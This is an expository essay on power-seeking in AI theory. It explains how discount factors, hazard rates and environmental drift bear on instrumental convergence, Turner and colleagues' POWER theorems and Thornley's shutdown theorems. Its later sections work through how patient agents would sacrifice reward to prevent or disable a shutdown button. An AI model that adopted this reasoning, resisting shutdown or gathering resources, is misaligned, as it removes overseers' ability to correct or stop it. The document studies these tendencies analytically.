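# Environmental change, mortality risk and discounting in theories of power-seeking

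## Discounting, planning horizons and power-seeking

In the theory of artificial agents, power-seeking is the tendency of a goal-directed system to gather resources, keep its options open and resist shutdown, largely regardless of its final goal. Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Gathering resources is a form of investment, in which the agent gives something up now to have more options later, so an agent that discounts later rewards heavily has little reason to do it. Several formal results on power-seeking therefore concern agents that weigh the far future almost as heavily as the present.

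In Menahem Yaari's 1965 model of a consumer with an uncertain lifetime, the risk of death affects saving much as a preference for earlier spending would, so even a patient person might behave impatiently. Similarly, an artificial agent in a dangerous or fast-changing world might have less reason to build up anything it will probably soon lose or find worthless.

### Markov decision processes and the discount factor

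Most of the theorems use a model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, which is a number for each state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions its possible moves, and the reward 1 whenever a parcel reaches its door. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected total reward from every starting state. The theorems assume that agents follow optimal policies, without learning or making mistakes.

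The total reward from a process with no end can be infinite, so researchers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and one with γ near 1 is patient, or farsighted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical motive for discounting besides the behavioural one: when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the total stays finite and the standard methods of computing optimal policies converge. At γ = 1, researchers usually replace the total with the long-run average reward per step, which is unaffected by any finite stretch of high or low rewards.

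If an agent can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units one step later, waiting is better when 2γ exceeds 1, so the best choice changes at γ = 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a forked path where the best branch changes at the same value. It also describes a fork where the left branch is best when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch is best in between. An agent that steadily becomes less patient can therefore switch from the left branch to the right and then back again.

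The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is commonly called the effective horizon (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to a choice. The cut-off is soft, since at γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps but about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100. A stricter definition, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. The last column below uses this definition with a fraction of 1 per cent.

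| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. An agent with γ = 0.99 is patient if it acts once a year and very impatient if it acts once a second. The effective horizon matters relative to the delays in the problem, such as the time needed to build a factory or learn a skill.

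AI research uses the word "horizon" for at least two other quantities. One is how far ahead an agent can compute. A chess player who can work out only four moves may still care a great deal about the result at move sixty, and so combine a short lookahead with a high discount factor. Such a player holds on to extra pieces because the end of the game is too far ahead to calculate, so a short lookahead can make gathering resources a better rule of thumb. The other is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. A system that can finish a month's work might place no value on anything that happens afterwards. The power-seeking theorems include neither quantity. Their only horizon is the one set by γ, and they assume an agent that computes the best policy however far ahead its consequences extend.

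### Instrumental convergence

The informal claim behind the theorems predates them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems with harmless goals could still do harm because of "drives", tendencies that will be present in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them. His example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built to play chess. It cannot play once it is switched off, so by its own standard almost any action that keeps it switched on is worth taking. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they would help it play.

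The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims he proposes include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the proposed aims fit under the heading of power.

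These arguments already depend on time, though mostly implicitly. Omohundro argues that agents have reason to improve themselves because a better algorithm performs better forever. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives two reasons to acquire resources quickly: the agent can use them for longer, and moving first is an advantage. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, so a goal that concerns only the next minute would not give an agent the same reason to preserve itself.

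Bostrom also considers discounting in two footnotes. In one, he notes that an agent with a very high discount rate (a low discount factor, in the terms used here) might not bother to develop a useful technology. In the other, however, he argues that an agent that discounts exponentially would keep expanding even though the speed of light limits its resources to polynomial growth. This is because discounting reduces the cost of launching one more probe in the distant future by the same factor as the gain.

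Discounting weakens the incentive to invest only to the extent that returns come later than the investment. Suppose an agent gives up reward c at step t to gain reward b at step t + d. The present value of this project is γ^t × (γ^d × b − c), and its sign depends on the delay d but not on the starting step t. A low γ can therefore make the project a bad one if the delay is long, however soon or late the project starts.

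Even if something would help an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The first is that some things would advance most goals, the second is that most agents will pursue those things, and the third, which is much stronger, is that agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. An agent can have other goals that count against the means. Arguments about discounting bear most directly on the first claim, since they concern how useful resources and options are to an agent with a given degree of patience.

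### POWER

To prove anything about power one needs a number for it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, proposed a measure they write in capitals, POWER. For a state s and discount factor γ it is

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of ( V*(s, γ) − R(s) )

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, meaning the largest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from s onwards under the reward function R. Each reward function represents a possible goal and has its own optimal policy. Averaging over many reward functions gives the state's value to an agent whose goal is unknown. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, since the agent has no control over being there. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ) and grow without limit as γ approaches 1.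 Multiplying by the inverse of this sum, (1−γ)/γ, keeps POWER finite. It turns the total into a weighted average per step, on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which modellers often use to represent shutdown, is one that the agent can never leave. It yields the same reward forever, 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead move from a state to either of two others and stay there forever, it picks the one with the higher reward. That reward averages 2/3, so the first state's POWER is 2/3. With three such options, it would be 3/4.

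A state that leads to more options can have less POWER if the agent has to wait for them and discounts future reward heavily. Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers two options immediately with one that offers three after a one-step corridor where the agent has no choice. The first state's POWER is 2/3. The agent receives an average reward of 1/2 in the corridor, which makes the second state's POWER 1/2 + γ/4. The second state therefore has more POWER only when the discount factor γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.5 the first state has more (0.67 against 0.63), and at γ = 0.99 the second does (0.75 against 0.67).

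In the same example, the state with two immediate options has 1/6 more POWER than the terminal state at every discount factor, but the difference is constant only because POWER is normalised. Without the normalisation, the average advantage of the two options over the dead end is γ/(1−γ) × 1/6, which is about 0.17 units of present reward at γ = 0.5, 1.5 units at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 units at γ = 0.99. (This is arithmetic on the definition, not a theorem of Turner and colleagues.) An impatient agent may therefore rank states exactly as a patient one does and yet give up much less to reach the better state. Whether the incentive to seek power gets weaker depends on whether "incentive" refers to the agent's ranking of states or to how much reward it would give up to reach a better one.

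### Hazard, drift and the argument

A hazard rate, usually written λ, is the chance per step that some disruptive event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting through t steps without the event is (1−λ)^t, and the average wait for the event is 1/λ steps. As *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out, a constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that an agent that has lasted a thousand steps faces the same risk at the next step as one that has just started.

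Environmental drift is change, not caused by the agent, in how the world works or in what its states are worth. A standard Markov decision process has no drift, because its transition rule and rewards are fixed and only the state varies. In real environments, a road closes, a competitor opens next door, a currency loses its value, or a new version of a program stops accepting old commands. Drift can be sudden or gradual, and it need not harm the agent.

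With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Results on power-seeking are strongest for patient agents.
2. A hazard acts like impatience: an agent that may not be around to collect later reward should weigh it less.
3. Environmental change is a hazard, because it can destroy the value of what an agent has built up.
4. So a fast-changing world weakens the incentive to gather options and resources.

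The steps come from separate literatures, and no published theorem appears to carry the argument from beginning to end.

Work on POWER supports the link between patience and power-seeking. Turner and colleagues conjecture, for instance, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor γ is close to 1. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier optimal policies might accumulate short-term POWER, while very patient ones accumulate long-term POWER. If so, impatience would change the kind of POWER an agent accumulates but would not stop it from accumulating POWER. The link is also specific to one family of models. Tarsney points out that the power-seeking theorems from reinforcement learning assume a discounted sum of separate rewards, while his own proofs use finite decision trees with a utility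 for each final outcome. His proofs contain no discount factor, and a risk of death would enter them as another chance branch, which would matter only through the final outcomes it leads to.

The step from hazard to impatience is the best supported. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives the ordinary discount factor from a known, constant hazard by setting γ = e^(−λ), which is nearly 1−λ for small λ, and interprets γ as the probability per step that the episode continues. In the simplest case, the agent cannot affect the hazard, and nothing it does before the hazard strikes changes its prospects afterwards. An agent that already discounts at γ and also faces a hazard λ then acts on an effective discount factor β = γ(1−λ). With γ = 0.99, a hazard of 1 per cent per step cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50, and a hazard of 10 per cent cuts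 it to about 9.

Drift often fails to meet that second condition, so the third premise is the most doubtful of the three. A change in the world rarely wipes out everything an agent has. A shift in demand may make a machine built for one product worthless, but cash stays useful and may even become more useful, since its owner can buy whatever the new conditions require.

The agent may also be able to reduce the hazard. Bostrom lists backup systems and perimeter defences among the uses for surplus resources. An agent that can use resources to make itself safer has a reason to gather them that it would not have in a safe world. Whether that reason outweighs the shorter horizon depends on how much risk each unit of resources removes.

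## How the theorems on optimal agents depend on the discount factor

The argument's first premise is that results on power-seeking are strongest for patient agents. Turner and colleagues published their main theorems in two versions, and the premise fits the earlier one better. That version, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, connects power-seeking to optimal behaviour only in the limits where the discount factor γ approaches 0 or 1. Some theorems in the later version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, hold at every discount factor, but they require a kind of symmetry that few environments have.

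### The two extremes of patience

In the earlier version, the environment is a finite, deterministic Markov decision process, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The paper defines instrumental convergence as occurring when moving to one available next state is optimal for a larger share of reward functions than moving to another.

There is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0. The theorem concerns the limit as γ approaches 0, because an agent with γ exactly 0 values only its current state's reward and is indifferent between all its moves. In that limit, the agent moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. Since all the rewards come from the same distribution, each of k neighbouring states is the best one for 1/k of the reward functions, whether it is a dead end or leads to every other state.

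The proof shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the next state add up to at most γ/(1−γ), measured when the agent arrives there. An optimal agent with γ = 0.1 will never give up more than about 0.11 units of reward in the next state for the sake of later rewards. With γ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.01. As γ shrinks, fewer reward functions have two neighbouring states whose rewards differ by no more than this limit.

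States still differ in POWER at this extreme. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the POWER of a state with k neighbours approaches k/(k+1) as γ approaches 0, which gives 0.8 for a junction with four exits and 0.5 for a dead end. But an agent next to both is equally likely to enter either, so a high POWER at a low discount factor does not indicate that agents will go there. The difference in POWER remains because the formula divides by γ, which cancels the factor that makes the agent indifferent to later reward.

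At the other extreme, as γ approaches 1, the loss from a detour disappears and only where the agent ends up matters. Suppose every route worth taking ends in a state where the agent stays forever. Each of these final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so if a group contains three quarters of them, the best policy ends in that group for three quarters of the reward functions.

Turner and colleagues apply this count to a small gridworld from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The agent can stop in any of 11 cells, one of which is a terminal state. For 10/11 of reward functions, the policy that is optimal as γ approaches 1 avoids the terminal state. The same fraction applies to avoiding a permanent stop in any other given cell. But the agent can pass through the other cells on the way to a better one, whereas it cannot leave the terminal state, so it must never enter that state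 unless stopping there is optimal.

The result extends to an agent that will end up in the terminal state unless it prevents this. Prevention is still optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the preventive action is. This extension relies on unlimited patience, because an agent with γ below 1 loses some value at every step it spends on prevention, and if prevention takes long enough, the loss can exceed the gain.

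### Delay between the extremes

The cost of waiting has a simple formula in terms of POWER. If an agent has to pass through a corridor of ℓ steps, with no choice on the way, before it reaches a state s′, then the POWER of the state where the corridor begins is

POWER(start, γ) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × (average reward) + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′, γ)

POWER at the start of a corridor of forced moves is a weighted average of the POWER at its far end and the POWER of having no choice at all. The second term gets more weight as the corridor gets longer or γ gets lower.

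In the previous section's comparison between two immediate options and three after a one-step corridor, the ranking switched at γ = 2/3. For a corridor of ℓ steps, it switches at γ = (2/3)^(1/ℓ), which is 0.96 for ten steps and 0.996 for a hundred. Even if the corridor led to infinitely many final states, its POWER would exceed that of the two immediate options only for γ above (1/3)^(1/ℓ), or about 0.90 for ten steps.

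POWER is an average over goals, but the premise also concerns what agents do. The next example, which is not from Turner and colleagues, shows how the share of goals that favour the larger set of options changes with γ. An agent can either enter a nearby state at once and stay there forever, or walk down a corridor of d states, spending one step in each, and then stay forever in the best of n final states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

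Multiplying each total by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average between 0 and 1. For the nearby state this average is simply its own reward, U. For the corridor it is

W = (1−γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(d−1) r_d) + γ^d × M

where r₁ to r_d are the rewards in the corridor and M is the highest reward among the n final states. The corridor is better when U is less than W. Because U is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this for any given W is exactly W, so the share of goals that favour the corridor is the average value of W. The corridor's rewards average 1/2 and have a total weight of 1−γ^d, and M averages n/(n+1). Hence

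share = (1−γ^d)/2 + γ^d × n/(n+1) = 1/2 + γ^d × (n−1)/(2(n+1))

With one corridor state and two final states, this gives (3+γ)/6, which matches a case Turner and colleagues work out in an appendix. The table gives the share for ten final states.

| Discount factor γ | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limit) | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.99 | 0.905 | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
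| 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.742 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The top row is 10/11, the same count as in the gridworld. In the lower rows, the result depends on the agent's patience relative to the delay. When the ten options are one step away, an agent with γ = 0.9 is nearly as drawn to them as a perfectly patient agent, but it is almost indifferent to them when they are twenty steps away.

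The share falls towards one half but never below it. Under these assumptions, impatience makes an agent indifferent to distant options but does not make it avoid them. When γ = 0.5 and d = 5, the agent still goes down the corridor for 51 per cent of goals, nearly always because of the rewards in its first few states. About half of these very impatient agents therefore end up with access to all ten final states.

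*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, and these bounds rise as more power is at stake. In the corridor example, a larger n raises the share, but the share stays below 1/2 + γ^d/2 however many final states there are. With d = 5, that ceiling is 0.795 at γ = 0.9 and 0.516 at γ = 0.5. If the reward at each step has an upper limit, the size of a distant prize has almost no effect on a sufficiently impatient agent.

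The formula is also specific to the uniform distribution. Under other distributions, the share of goals for which a route is optimal can rise and then fall as γ increases. Suppose the corridor has one state and leads to a single final state, so that neither route offers more options. With uniform rewards, each route is optimal for half of all goals at every γ. If rewards instead have density 2r, so that high rewards are more common than low ones, the nearby state is optimal for a share 1/2 + γ(1−γ)/9. This share is half at both extremes of γ and about 53 per cent at γ = 0.5. The corridor route averages two rewards, which makes its outcome less variable. That is a slight disadvantage here, and the averaging is greatest when the agent is moderately patient.

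### When more patience stops mattering

Turner and colleagues call a value of γ an "optimal policy shift" if the set of optimal policies for a given reward function changes at that value. Such shifts are possible only where the agent may have to choose between less reward soon and more reward later. An agent that can reach every state in one step and stay there goes straight to the best state, whatever the value of γ.

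One of their theorems ties shifts to instrumental convergence. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, instrumental convergence exists somewhere ahead of a state exactly when the share of goals that favour some course of action from that state varies with γ. At γ = 0, every next state is favoured by the same share of goals, and the shares change continuously as γ rises, so one next state can be favoured by more goals than another only if the shares vary. For goals of this kind, every tendency therefore depends on patience. If the distribution of goals favoured certain states, as the goals of real agents presumably do, a tendency could already be present at γ = 0.

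For any single reward function, the optimal policy changes only finitely many times as γ increases. In an environment with |S| states, the ranking of two courses of action can reverse at most 2|S| − 2 times, so with ten states, an agent that grows steadily more patient can switch its preference between the two at most 18 times. Above some threshold value of γ, the optimal policy stops changing. A policy that is optimal for every γ above such a threshold is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one always exists.

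The threshold depends on the goal. Suppose an agent can either stop now in a state worth 1−ε per step, or spend one step at reward 0 and then stay in a state worth 1 per step. Waiting is better when γ exceeds 1−ε, so if ε is 0.001, the agent waits only when γ is above 0.999. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no discount factor below 1 exceeds the threshold for every goal. But as γ approaches 1, the proportion of goals whose optimal policy would still change at a higher γ approaches zero.

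The same calculation shows which goals are insensitive to impatience. If the state available now is worth only 0.1 per step, the threshold is 0.1, so even a very short-sighted agent waits. As γ falls, agents that are nearly indifferent about where they end up change their behaviour long before agents for whom one outcome is far better than the rest. The effect on a population of agents is gradual, with no critical discount factor at which they all stop seeking power at once, because the share of goals for which behaviour shifts at any particular value of γ between 0 and 1 is zero.

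Optimal agents also do not always head for the state with the most POWER, even as γ approaches 1. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of four final states, w, x, y and z, or to a hub that leads on to x, y and z. The hub has POWER 3/4 and w has POWER 1/2. In the limit, going to w is the best next move for 25 per cent of goals (those for which w has the highest reward of the four), and going to the hub is best for only 15 per cent. Most agents that want x, y or z go there directly, because passing through the hub is better only if its own reward is higher still. Turner and colleagues give a similar counterexample, and the later version of their paper has an appendix on cases in which gaining POWER is a detour.

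### Theorems that hold at every discount factor

The later version relies on symmetry in the environment instead of the assumption of independent rewards. Its basic object is the visit distribution, a list of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. If an agent goes from s₀ to s₁ and then stays in s₂ forever, the list has 1 for s₀, γ for s₁ and γ²/(1−γ) for s₂. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent could do from there, whatever its goal.

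Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door opens into a room L, which leads only to the final state L₁. The right door opens into a room R, which leads to a choice of two final states, R₁ and R₂. If a reward function makes the left door better, we can swap the rewards of L and R and those of L₁ and R₁. The right door then offers exactly what the left door offered before, plus another option, while the left door offers the rewards that R and R₁ had before, which were worse. So each reward function that favours the left door has a partner that favours the right, and no two share a partner.

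Turner and colleagues generalise this pairing. They reassign a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. An inequality holds "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as violate it. (The formal definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is a special case.) If the visit distributions available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then for most reward functions the first action leads to at least as much POWER. Under a further condition on how the agent can reach the states involved, the first action is also at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

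The discount factor does not affect this argument because the relabelling swaps each state with one that the agent would reach at the same step, so both are discounted equally whatever γ is. Taken at face value, these theorems contradict the first premise, since they require no minimum γ.

The theorems establish only the direction of the tendency, however, and its size still depends on γ. With independent uniform rewards, the right door is optimal for 51.8 per cent of goals at γ = 0.1, 61.7 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 66.6 per cent at γ = 0.9, approaching two thirds as γ approaches 1. (These percentages come from integrating over the five rewards and are not in the paper.) A very impatient agent chooses between the doors almost entirely by the rewards of the first two rooms. So the premise still stands as a claim about how many goals favour the larger set of options, even where the theorems hold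 at every γ.

The symmetry is also easy to break. In the corridor example, the agent can enter the nearby state at the first step and stay there permanently, but the ten final states are several steps away. No relabelling of the states turns one option into a copy of the other, so the theorem does not apply.

This matters for goals that consist of avoiding one bad state. Suppose an agent can either stop in a single nearby state or walk through a corridor of five states to one of ten final states. Excluding the starting state, there are sixteen states, and each goal gives one of them a reward of 0 and the other fifteen a reward of 1. The agent should stop nearby for the five goals whose bad state is in the corridor, and take the corridor for the one goal whose bad state is the nearby one. It is indifferent for the remaining ten, because it can pick a different final state. Of the six goals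 with a strict preference, five therefore favour the single nearby state over the ten final states, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

### Theorems for agents that maximise average reward

The most widely applicable theorems in the later version are about average-reward agents, which maximize their long-run average reward (γ = 1). Rewards collected on the way to where the agent ends up don't affect this average, so only the states it keeps visiting forever matter. In a deterministic environment these states form cycles, and staying in one state is a cycle of length one. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of cycles contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining cycles, then for most reward functions average-reward agents are at least as likely to end up in the larger set. In particular, when there is somewhere else to stay,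 these agents tend not to end up in any one given state, including a terminal state.

A theorem that ignores delay needs far less symmetry than the theorems that hold for every γ. It does not matter how long the routes are, whether they run through corridors or what the agent meets on the way. But such a theorem does not cover agents that care about delay.

Part of the result extends below γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ and bound its rate of change over the whole range from 0 to 1. A state with strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 therefore also has more at discount factors close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. If one state offers two options immediately and another offers three at the end of a corridor, the discount factor above which the second state has more POWER rises towards 1 as the corridor gets longer.

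Behaviour carries over less reliably to γ = 1. In the sixteen-state example, an average-reward agent ignores a single bad step in the corridor, so the two options tie under the five goals that favoured stopping nearby, and the only strict preference left is for the corridor. The majority of strict preferences in this family of goals therefore favours stopping nearby at every γ below 1, including 0.9999, but the corridor at γ = 1. Independent rewards drawn from a continuous distribution do not produce such a jump, because exact ties then have probability zero and the shares converge smoothly, as in the table above.

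The average-reward theorems are therefore less informative about a patient agent, with γ slightly below 1, when more of its possible goals make the final states equally good, or nearly so. An agent whose goal makes one distant outcome much better than the others behaves as the theorems describe even at moderate discount factors. Many everyday tasks are closer to the opposite case, because they can be finished in many equally good ways and the main concern is to avoid trouble along the way.

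The conjecture that patient agents take resources from others is still unproved in the later version, and none of the theorems includes a second agent. The earlier version ends with another open question, whether the ranking of courses of action stops changing above some discount factor. Turner and colleagues conjecture that two courses are optimal for equal shares of goals either at every γ or at finitely many values of γ. This would imply that the ranking does stop changing, but no theorem in the paper proves that it does.

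### Where POWER is highest

The discount factor also changes which states have the most POWER. Consider a maze on a grid, where the agent can move one cell in any open direction or stay put, and each cell's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. It is roughly the same at every junction, because only the number of adjacent cells matters. At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze. A junction near the edge may have as many exits as one in the middle, but its farthest cell is at least 10 steps away, compared with at most 7 from the middle. The same pattern appears on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

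These calculations support the earlier suggestion that impatient agents seek short-term POWER. An impatient agent that wants to keep its options open looks for the nearest junction, and it can usually find one without interfering with other agents. Patient agents would all be drawn to the same few cells, which makes conflict between them easier to imagine. This point about conflict is speculative because the calculations involve only one agent at a time.

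The heat maps that usually accompany such calculations compare the POWER of different cells at a given γ, but they can hide how small the differences are. On a three-by-three grid, as γ approaches 0, the POWER of the central cell approaches 5/6, or 0.83, because it has five possible next states (counting itself). A corner has three, and its POWER approaches 0.75. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 0.9, because the agent can walk from anywhere on the grid to the best of the nine cells and stay there. The centre still has the most POWER at high discount factors, but its advantage shrinks to zero in this limit.

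A theorem in the earlier version explains why. If state A can reach state B, A has strictly more POWER than B in the limit γ = 1 only if A can also reach cycles that B cannot. In a world where the agent can always return to earlier states, all states therefore have the same POWER in that limit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a rich and complex environment may contain only a single cycle, and that their limit results are of little use there.

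The total reward at stake follows the same pattern. An agent in a corner of the small grid can reach the centre in two steps, so it loses less than 2 units of reward by being in the corner, however patient it is. But if it enters a terminal state, the loss continues at every later step, and the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Greater patience therefore greatly strengthens the incentive to avoid permanent losses, but has much less effect on the incentive to avoid recoverable ones, such as losing a tool that the agent could replace in a day. The first premise is thus most secure when losses of power are permanent.

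### Moving an optimal policy to another discount factor

The comparisons so far vary γ while holding the goals, or their distribution, fixed. If the goals can vary too, a low discount factor does not rule out any behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove this in an appendix to the later version, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* lists the transfer of incentives between discount rates among its contributions.

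Let R be any reward function, γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V(s) the optimal value of each state under the two. For any other discount factor γ* between 0 and 1, define a new reward function

R′(s) = V(s) − γ* × max E[V(s′)]

where the maximum is over the agent's actions and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. An agent with reward R′ and discount factor γ* then has exactly the same optimal policies as the agent with R and γ.

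The proof uses the Bellman equation, under which the optimal value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best next state. Rearranging the definition of R′ gives V(s) = R′(s) + γ* × max E[V(s′)], which is the Bellman equation for R′ at γ*. That equation has only one solution, so V is also the new agent's optimal value function. For both agents, the best action is the one with the highest expected V(s′), regardless of the discount factor.

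In a small example of the construction, an agent can either stay in state x, with a reward of 0.6 per step, or spend one step in a corridor c, with a reward of 0, and then stay in y, with a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, V(x) = 6, V(c) = 9 and V(y) = 10, so the agent takes the corridor. At γ = 0.5, with the same rewards, V(x) = 1.2 and V(c) = 1, so the agent stays in x. The construction with γ* = 0.5 changes the rewards to 3 for x, 4 for c and 5 for y. With these rewards and γ* = 0.5, V(x) is again 6 and V(c) is again 9, so the agent takes the corridor.

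The corridor, which had the lowest reward of the three states, now has a higher reward than x. In effect, R′ rewards the agent in advance for getting closer to y. As γ* approaches 0, the new reward function approaches V, and an agent that looks only one step ahead can carry out the long-term plan by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. Similarly, a person who enjoys having money will save it without thinking about what it will buy later.

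The transfer result shows which behaviours are possible at a given discount factor, but not how common they are. If the original rewards are independent across states, the new ones generally are not, because states that lead to high-reward states now have high rewards themselves. The shares in the table assume independent rewards at each discount factor, so they do not describe these transferred goals. But the construction works in both directions and assigns exactly one new reward function to each old one, so any distribution of goals that produces a given amount of power-seeking at γ = 0.99 has a counterpart that produces the same amount at γ = 0.5.

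The first premise therefore needs a qualification. Impatience weakens the incentive to gather options if the agent's goals stay the same while its patience falls. This condition fits an agent with a settled goal whose world becomes more dangerous. It is less relevant when someone chooses the rewards with the agent's impatience in mind. A designer who wants a short-sighted agent to finish long projects can reward the intermediate steps, and if those steps include acquiring money, access or tools, the agent will pursue them at any discount factor.

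## Patience in the theorems on shutdown

Greater patience strengthens the incentive to avoid permanent losses most of all, and shutdown is the standard example of such a loss. The first premise should therefore find support in theorems about shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves the result closest to that premise. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley argues that an agent has to be patient to be useful, and that the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button.

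### Paying to control the button

In Thornley's basic model, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. His First Theorem concerns agents that have consistent preferences, think at least one step ahead and do not mind tampering with the button in itself. If such an agent prefers staying on to being shut down, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers being shut down, it will try to cause one. The theorem does not require patience. Because tampering has no other effect in this model, even a slight preference based on later rewards that the agent hardly values is enough to make it tamper.

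The Second Theorem suggests that such preferences will be common. Suppose an agent can find 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, and for any two prospects, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must then have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

The Third Theorem adds a cost. Thornley represents how far the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, its utility at that step. The theorem has five conditions:

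- Option Set Independence: the agent's ranking of two prospects does not depend on which other prospects are available.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
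- Patience: the agent would give up e units of utility at an earlier step to gain k × e units at a later one, and would turn down e extra units at the earlier step if they cost l × e units at the later one.

The proof compares two histories that are identical until the later step, where one continues and the other ends in shutdown. Suppose the agent prefers to continue or is indifferent. By Patience, it prefers a version of the continuing history with e fewer units early on and k × e more later. By Transitivity, it also prefers this version to shutdown, so it accepts an early loss in a history where it stays on. If it prefers shutdown instead, the same reasoning shows that it would forgo e extra units early on to be shut down later.

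In Thornley's two-period example, a fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first. It is also indifferent between being shut down after the first period and staying on for a second period in which it finds nothing. It therefore prefers finding nothing in the first period and 101 facts in the second to finding 50 facts in the first and then being shut down, so it will give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

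An agent that adds up discounted facts has this preference only if 101γ exceeds 50, which means a discount factor γ above about 0.495. The most it would give up in the first period is just under 101γ facts, which is 10 whole facts at γ = 0.1, 90 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. If the later step is d steps away, k and l must both exceed 1/γ^d. For a delay of ten steps, this threshold is 1.1 at γ = 0.99, 2.9 at γ = 0.9 and 1,024 at γ = 0.5. For every γ above zero, some k and l are large enough, so the theorem can apply at any positive discount factor. But a very impatient agent resists shutdown only for very large later gains, and its environment may not contain any.

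The cost can also be time. Suppose the agent finds the same number of facts at every step, and someone will press the button after d steps unless the agent spends all d steps disabling it. Facts found after step d carry a share γ^d of the total discounted value, so disabling the button is worthwhile only if γ^d exceeds one half. An agent with γ = 0.9 would spend up to 6 steps on it, and one with γ = 0.99 up to 68. (This calculation and the ones above with explicit discount factors are not Thornley's; his theorem does not assume exponential discounting.)

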